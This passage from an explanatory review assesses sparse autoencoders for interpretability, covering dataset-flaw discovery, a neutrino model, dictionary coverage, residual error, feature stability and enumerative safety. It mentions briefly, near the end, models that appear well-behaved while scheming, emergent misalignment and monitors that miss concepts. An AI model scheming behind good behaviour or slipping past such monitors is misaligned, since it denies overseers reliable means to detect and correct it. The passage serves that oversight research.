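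Simpler methods have matched SAEs at finding other dataset flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong grammar labels with an SAE feature, but these also showed up where a logistic regression's confident predictions differed from the labels. That method requires labels, so it couldn't have found the Tulu pattern. The DeepMind team thought it would probably have noticed the question marks in its harmless prompts without an SAE.

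These cases suggest that SAE features save time more often than they reveal something other methods can't detect. The features offer many candidate properties, and a researcher can read their labels without first guessing what might be wrong. Once the researcher knows the pattern, a word count or a simple classifier is usually enough to measure it.

### A neutrino detector

The most direct comparison with PCA comes from physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from simulated data for IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. IceCube records pulses of light and marks a pulse as "auxiliary" if no neighbouring sensor recorded light at nearly the same time. Such pulses are more likely to be noise.

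PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these summaries and looked for features that tracked physical properties. To pass, a feature had to track a property in new events, and still do so when they compared only events with similar brightness, direction and numbers of pulses. Very few features passed. The best responded to bright, "clean" events, which have almost no auxiliary pulses, and another responded to events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses.

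The tenth principal component showed similar structure. The table gives AUCs on new events, first for all events and then for the hardest of the matched comparisons.

| Property | SAE feature | Tenth component | SAE feature, matched | Tenth component, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.911 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.727 |
| Mostly auxiliary | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.845 |
| Bright | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.516 | 0.750 |

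Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues correctly report that PCA combined clean and auxiliary activity in one direction, while the SAE separated them. This separation isn't clearly an advantage, because clean events and mostly auxiliary events are opposite ends of one quantity, the share of pulses that are auxiliary, and a single component can represent both ends.

The SAE also did not separate cleanness from brightness. Its best feature for clean events still distinguished bright ones from dim ones with an AUC of 0.821. The feature in the last row of the table rose with brightness on average but was nearly useless for individual events. Another 329 features rose or fell steadily, though mostly weakly, with the share of auxiliary pulses, so the SAE spread one continuous variable over much of its dictionary.

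Someone who looked at only the first few PCA components would have missed the tenth, but PCA gives the same components whenever it is run on the same data. When the researchers trained the SAE from four random starts, a feature for clean events appeared every time and passed all the tests in three of the four. The feature for auxiliary events passed them all only in the original SAE.

A linear probe did better than either method at predicting which events PolarBERT would get badly wrong. Its AUC for distinguishing the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest was 0.925. A classifier using five basic measurements, including brightness and the number of pulses, reached 0.787. No single SAE feature passed validation for this task. Probes also recovered information about event shape that no single feature captured.

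Removing the SAE feature for clean events changed PolarBERT's direction error by only 0.03 degrees, so the network had recorded the quality of each event without using it to estimate direction. This result led the researchers to train a second output to predict the size of the error from the same 256 numbers. Keeping the fifth of events with the lowest predicted error reduced the median error from 51.3 to 3.2 degrees. Keeping the brightest fifth instead gave a median error of 20.2 degrees. A linear probe did almost as well as the second output, at 3.4 degrees. The SAE also showed that the second output relied on event quality, but the output's accuracy came from the full set of 256 numbers.

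### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that results like these fit a pattern in which SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. In the probing and steering tests where SAEs did badly, researchers chose the concept in advance. In hypothesis generation, they use the SAE to find it. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researchers didn't know beforehand that it predicted clicks.

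Peng and colleagues favor SAEs for finding unknown patterns mainly because an SAE reduces an almost unlimited range of possible concepts to a list that is detailed but short enough to search. The researcher can then select the concepts that meet some condition, such as predicting clicks. Probes and steering prompts start from a concept, so they are less suited to producing such a list. Peng and colleagues also point out that unreliable features can still help with discovery. If a feature for surprise is active on only some surprising headlines, a detector built from it will miss the rest. But the feature can still suggest surprise as a concept, and the researcher can then check every headline for it without the SAE. The paper's 2025 title advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts, but the 2026 version says they may prove useful there too.

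Unreliable SAE features can still be a good source of ideas, because researchers can check the suggestions and catch those that are false or imprecise. But checking can't reveal a pattern that the SAE never suggested. The headline SAEs lost some of the information that predicted clicks, and the neutrino SAE had no good feature for reconstruction error. In both cases, a supervised model trained on the original vectors showed that something was missing, but not what it was. Researchers who use SAEs for discovery should run the same comparison to see how much they may have overlooked.

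The neutrino study is also weaker evidence of discovery than its title suggests. The researchers found the successful features by ranking all 1,024 against properties they had already defined. They also looked for features that varied with an event's direction, without first defining a property to match. They found many candidates, but none survived the matched comparisons.

The two groups of results also differ in the strength of their baselines. Probing and steering have supervised methods that need little compute and that researchers have refined for years. For discovery, SAEs were mostly compared with language-model procedures that ran on smaller samples or that SAE advocates had assembled. Movva and Peng are the lead authors of both HypotheSAEs and the position paper. When other researchers built a simple language-model baseline for comparing models, it performed well.

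The case for using SAEs for discovery is strongest when a collection is too large for a language model to read affordably, nobody has a list of properties to check, and each text has several relevant properties. The BERTopic comparison, which used the same embeddings and almost the same procedure for both methods, supports this. A similar experiment with principal or independent components instead of SAE features would show whether the benefit depends on sparsity or whether any reasonable set of directions would provide it, as long as a text can have more than one property.

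## Studying a few features closely or covering a whole model

A researcher who searches a data set with SAE features can tolerate gaps in the dictionary, because each suggestion can be checked against the texts. Explaining the network is more demanding, because a mislabelled feature leads to a wrong explanation and a missing one may hide the behaviour the researcher is worried about. Work on one of these problems leaves less time for the other. A team can spend a year testing a few features thoroughly, or it can account for more of the network with features that nobody has tested well.

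### Testing a single feature

The Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is still a good example of thorough testing, although the model was small even then. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81 per cent were in Arabic script, a measure called precision.

High precision leaves open whether the feature is active on all Arabic text. This is its sensitivity, also called recall:

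sensitivity = precision × P(feature active) / P(concept present)

Suppose the feature were active on 0.1 per cent of all tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the data, so the feature would be active on 0.81 × 0.1 / 0.13, or 62 per cent, of the Arabic tokens. If it were active on 0.15 per cent of all tokens, that share would rise to 93 per cent. Someone who read only the passages with the highest values might see no difference between the two cases.

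Weak activations need separate attention because most of the Arabic feature's errors were at low values. A weak value can mean that the concept is faintly present, that something related is present, or that another variable is interfering. A higher threshold removes many of these cases, but it also excludes more real instances of the concept.

The remaining test is causal. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected from its label, but a fuller test would also check that removing it doesn't affect predictions of other text.

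Low sensitivity is a common weakness of these features. For instance, the living-room feature in the 2025 probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues missed French translations of the phrase. The problem could be the label rather than the feature, since "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been accurate. Either way, a monitor that relied on the original label would miss the French cases.

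In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on words that have their own feature, which causes misses that are harder to predict. More training data does not seem to fix this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. Nanda named low sensitivity and missing features among the problems that lowered his expectations of SAEs.

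### Concepts found

Coverage has at least three meanings: the share of a network's concepts that have a feature, the share of the variance that the features explain, and the share of the network's behaviour that they account for. A dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

An SAE can explain most of the variance in a layer while finding few of its variables. Suppose a layer has 1,000 variables, and the 50 most common account for 80 per cent of the variance. An SAE that finds only those 50 explains 80 per cent of the variance but has found only 5 per cent of the variables. If one of the other 950 determines whether the model refuses a certain kind of request, the SAE can't help explain that refusal. In tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs explained two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions.

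To measure what share of a model's concepts an SAE has found, a researcher needs a list of concepts that the model definitely has. Templeton and colleagues used the London boroughs, and their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for about 60 per cent of them. They also looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept appears in the data largely predicts whether the SAE learns it.

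Such lists contain only concepts that people thought to write down, and a model may have others. Boroughs also have names, which makes their features easy to recognise. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of Sonnet's concepts that are harder to name the dictionary contained.

Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature would take much more compute than training the model itself. Bushnaq has questioned this because a model's parameter count limits how many features it can represent. The total number of features is unknown, so nobody can say what fraction of them any dictionary contains. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still lists this as an open problem, along with how much the missing features matter in practice.

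### The variance that remains unexplained

Explained variance is easier to compute because it needs no list. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Comparing these figures between projects is risky, though, because a few very large activations can dominate the total and projects leave out different tokens. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Google's Gemma Scope releases exclude tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Qwen Scope, a similar set for Alibaba's models, filters out unusually large activations without specifying the cut-off. The paper therefore evaluates those SAEs with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median activation length.

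A larger dictionary explains more of the variance, but Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what is left over. For SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features per token, they fitted the unexplained share U to the number of features W:

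U = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

Halving the second term takes about nine times as many features. Getting U within one percentage point of its limit would take about 47 million features, and the limit of 18.6 per cent would remain however large the SAE became.

They then asked whether the errors follow a pattern. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

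x − x̂ ≈ Bx

A linear map could predict about half of an SAE's error vector from the activation, which suggests that the error is not just noise. The share varied from 15 to 72 per cent between SAEs. A simple explanation is that the SAE has no features for some directions. Whatever an activation contains along those directions goes into the error, and a linear map can predict it.

The part that no linear map could predict stayed near 12.2 per cent of the total variance, whatever the size of the SAE. Together with the fitted curve, this gives a rough breakdown:

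| Part of the unexplained variance | 16,384 features | About 1 million features | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable with more features | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Linearly predictable, but not removed by more features | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Not linearly predictable | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% | 18.6% |

The last column is an extrapolation, and the breakdown assumes that the 12.2 per cent would stay constant in much larger SAEs. But other tests support treating the unpredictable part as a different kind of error from the rest. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well, and its features were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable part also raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to that part's size.

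Two attempts to shrink it had limited success. Searching for better feature values for each activation helped only slightly, so the encoder's choice of features was not the main problem. Using SAE outputs from earlier layers helped more.

The gaps are also concentrated on certain tokens. Large SAEs tend to reconstruct badly the same tokens that small ones do, so a larger dictionary mostly improves on the smaller one without fixing its worst failures. Features that explain 80 per cent on average can therefore explain far less in some passages.

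Work from 2026 has mostly offered explanations for the remaining error rather than reducing it. Bhalla et al. and Dalili and Mahdavi showed that a dictionary of single directions can represent curved or many-dimensional variables poorly, which could account for some of the error. Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with written descriptions, but these explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, no better than a large SAE.

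### Behaviour accounted for

The usual way to measure behaviour is to replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report this as the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss with the layer's activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12, the share recovered is 98 per cent. Setting the activations to zero ruins the model, so almost any sensible reconstruction will score well. Even with a score of 98 per cent, the loss in this example rises by 0.2, which is large for a language model.

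Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that, at similar levels of unexplained variance, SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the outputs of individual sublayers. They suggest this is because all information between layers passes through the residual stream, whereas each sublayer adds only a little to it. SAEs that explain the same share of variance can therefore capture quite different amounts of the model's behaviour.

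One response is to train SAEs to preserve the model's behaviour. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained some finished SAEs further with a second penalty, which grows as the reconstructions change the model's predictions. This should favour features that affect the output over features that only account for a lot of variance.

An average over ordinary text still says little about any one behaviour. Attribution graphs, like the one that started the line-breaking study, try to account for a single answer. They usually rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take the input of a model's MLP sublayer (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) and rebuild its output. The procedure is roughly as follows:

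1. Run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often the graphs would explain the model's behaviour in general.

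One kind of failure comes from step 2, which fixes the attention patterns. The graph can then show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to a given token. In the line-breaking study, the reason the heads attended where they did was central to the mechanism, so Gurnee and colleagues had to analyse the heads separately.

The choice of transcoder also affects the graph. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature contribute to the output of several layers, so it does not need a copy of that feature in each. On an example prompt for Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues needed fewer features to reach a given share of the total influence with a cross-layer transcoder than with separate ones. A smaller graph is easier to read, though it may still leave out something important. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the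 number of layers unless researchers use special methods. The release includes them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### What coverage costs

Gemma Scope shows roughly how much work it takes to cover even modest models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and 30 million features. The full set, which includes several levels of sparsity at each location, has over 2,000 SAEs.

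Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, storing 8 billion activations from one location takes about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Storing the activations was still cheaper than rerunning the language models for every SAE. The project used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), about 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's.

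A single SAE takes much less compute. For an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day, not counting the time needed to produce them. Most of the compute goes to repeating this for every layer, sublayer and level of sparsity. The successor for Gemma 3 was larger still, requiring about 110 petabytes of storage and over a trillion trained parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

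Even this much data contains few examples of rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 4 times in the training data of the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs and about 16 times in that of the largest. Training on 4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096 takes nearly a million updates, and the concept would influence about four of them, so the SAE seems very unlikely to learn a dedicated feature for it.

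The difference in human time is even larger. If testing one feature properly takes two hours, testing twenty would take a working week, and testing the 16,384 features of a single small SAE would take about 16 working years. Testing all 30 million features in Gemma Scope would take 30,000 working years.

Language models can write and score descriptions for every feature, but those scores cover only part of what a careful test would. A more realistic plan is to use measurements that take little compute on many features to choose a few for close study. Wang and colleagues did this in their study of emergent misalignment, narrowing 2.1 million features to ten before reading the texts that activate them.

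Independent component analysis can help researchers choose which layers to train an SAE on. Liu and Han used it to compare layers with little compute, and found that components in early layers mostly respond to single tokens, while those in later layers depend on more context. Based on this finding, someone studying long-range context could skip the early layers.

### SAEs for a single subject

Another way to limit the resources needed is to cover one subject well. An SAE for biology does not need features for legal contracts, and a small one may learn concepts that are too rare for a general SAE.

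An informal comparison from 2024 tried three ways to do this on Gemma 2B, an early Google model, using collections of 1 to 10 million tokens from textbooks on subjects such as biology and mathematics. The researcher could continue training a general SAE on the textbooks, train a small new SAE on them from scratch, or train a small SAE on whatever the general one failed to reconstruct:

S(x) ≈ x − G(x)

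where G is the general SAE and S is the specialised one. The idea behind the third method is that G already handles matters such as grammar, which leaves all of S's features free for the subject.

The first two methods preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But continued training hardly changed what the general SAE's features responded to, so it produced no new concepts to study. The specialised SAEs' features were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to existing ones. Two people rated 100 random mathematics features from each of the second and third methods, without knowing which method produced them, and judged the third method's features to be more specific to mathematics. The third method's features included ones for factorised expressions and for the base case of a proof by induction.

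These results cover one model and a few subjects, and the best method depended on the measure, as it does for coverage in general. A researcher would choose the specialised SAE to find new concepts to examine, but not to get a faithful reconstruction.

A subject SAE needs a collection of texts about its subject, so it will not help safety researchers with a problem that nobody thought to collect texts about. DeepMind's results also suggest caution, since its SAEs still did worse than a plain linear probe on harmful requests after further training on chat data.

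### Why PCA on chosen inputs is different

PCA on chosen inputs narrows the question much further, and it is a mistake to judge it by how much of the model it covers. The researcher deliberately holds most variables constant, so the result describes only how the network represents the differences the researcher put into the inputs.

The high percentages reported for the character counts and the personas are easy to misread because they describe variation among averages, not among the activations themselves. For example, a good map of character counts need not account for what the words mean.

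PCA on a broad corpus could easily explain all the variance in a model's activations, because the full set of components reproduces every activation exactly. But most of those components would mean nothing to a reader, so explained variance measures understanding only if someone understands the components.

### Would another training run find the same features?

Studying a feature closely is more useful if the feature reflects something stable about the network. If it appears in one SAE but not in another trained on the same network, the researcher may have spent two hours studying an artifact of the SAE's training.

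Ghosh and colleagues summarise the earlier evidence, which is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features, but Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are similar, even between different language models. In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues suggested how both findings could be true. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in small subspaces that recurred from run to run. This resembles the rotation ambiguity of PCA.

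Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They paired each feature of an SAE trained on less data with one feature of the 500-million-token version, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. In the table, "same partner" means that both pairings chose the same feature. A "strict match" also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees). The results are for Gemma 2 2B.

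| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The usual test scores barely reflected this. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction and accuracy in detecting a topic with a single feature were both very close to those of the 500-million-token version. Two SAEs can therefore score almost equally well with largely different features.

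Having the same partner also doesn't guarantee that the paired features mean the same thing. In one low-similarity pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting. In a medium-similarity pair, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code. Only the high-similarity pair shared a meaning, with both features responding to comparative adjectives such as those followed by "than".

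The true agreement between independent runs could be lower than the table suggests. In two of the three example pairs, the feature had the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of possible numbers, this is very unlikely unless the two runs began from the same random weights, which would tend to make their features more alike. The study also has no second 500-million-token run, so it's unclear how far 29 per cent is below the best achievable figure.

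Researchers who need a dictionary only for searching text or reconstructing activations can apparently do without most of the training data. Anyone making a claim about a particular feature should check that it reappears in SAEs trained from different random starts. McDougall and colleagues have made this easier by releasing such SAEs for one setting at each of several layers.

### Is there a single correct list?

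With enough data, training runs would converge on the same features if there were one best dictionary and training could find it. Ghosh and colleagues prove a result of this kind, and its assumptions include both conditions. The circle in the constructed example has no single best dictionary, because eight evenly spaced features describe it equally well after any rotation. Two runs could therefore learn different features, however much data they used, without either being wrong.

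Even a unique best dictionary might not match the features the network uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can give each of the four kinds of object its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. If it instead had separate features for blue, red, square and circle, each object would activate two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the four combined features, although the network uses colour and shape separately.

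Sparsity can also favour the separate list. If three colours and three shapes were present at once in every combination, the combined list would need nine active features and the separate list only six. In both cases the outcome depends on the statistics of the data, not on what later layers do with the activations. Bushnaq's example of animals and their attributes leads to the same difficulty.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a person learns something useful from either list. A feature for red squares shows that the model represents redness and squareness, and adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers gives the effect of "red". Critics answer that the same could be said of the raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the SAE was supposed to work out which combinations the network uses.

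Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. Researchers can use either SAE features or principal components to find out whether a model represents redness at all. But to explain how the model computes an answer, they need the variables that later layers use, and the wrong set can make a simple mechanism look like many interconnected parts. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results compared SAEs to clustering methods, which can be useful without revealing any true set of directions. The participant also welcomed attribution-graph researchers' acceptance that people may have to adjust the features by hand.

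### How complete does understanding need to be?

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from a plan known as enumerative safety. Researchers would list everything a model represents and conclude that the model is safe if nothing on the list is dangerous. Engels and colleagues describe the related goal of ambitious interpretability as breaking a network down into programs and the variables those programs use.

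The plan needs high coverage because it treats a failed search as evidence that a concept is absent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous concept, and that if it does, the dictionary would contain a recognisable feature for it 60 per cent of the time, as with the London boroughs. If a search finds nothing, the researcher should still put the chance at 29 per cent. With 99 per cent coverage, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. These figures are illustrative and hold only if the feature would be correctly labelled and someone would notice it among millions.

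Marks doubts that interpretability needs to be so complete. He thinks exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability may not offer much more than the vague, approximate kind, and that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the approximate kind should be useful already. He was therefore content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He agreed that people who had counted on enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

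He also attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing what a model does internally when no available data isolate the process of interest, as he tried to do with SHIFT. That work needs a few features with reliable meanings, and a complete dictionary would add little.

Nanda described the original hopes for SAEs as finding unknown concepts, representing them crisply and, ideally, decomposing the model completely. He thought only the first still looked promising. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific safety problems, using measurable tasks to test whether a method helps.

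Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the older goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers who understand a network's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit the same outward behaviour, such as whether a well-behaved model is sincere or scheming. He also thought the field was making real progress, and cited work that finds small circuits and checks rigorously that they account for a behaviour.

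The evidence so far favours Marks and Nanda on what is useful now. The useful SAE results, such as the toxic persona feature, came from dictionaries with large gaps, and nobody has used a complete inventory to show that a model is safe. But this doesn't address Gao's argument, which concerns models whose behaviour gives no useful clue. An approximate method can show that a model represents something dangerous, because one well-tested feature is enough. Showing that it represents nothing dangerous would take far better coverage than any current dictionary has, and probably some agreement on what a complete list would contain.
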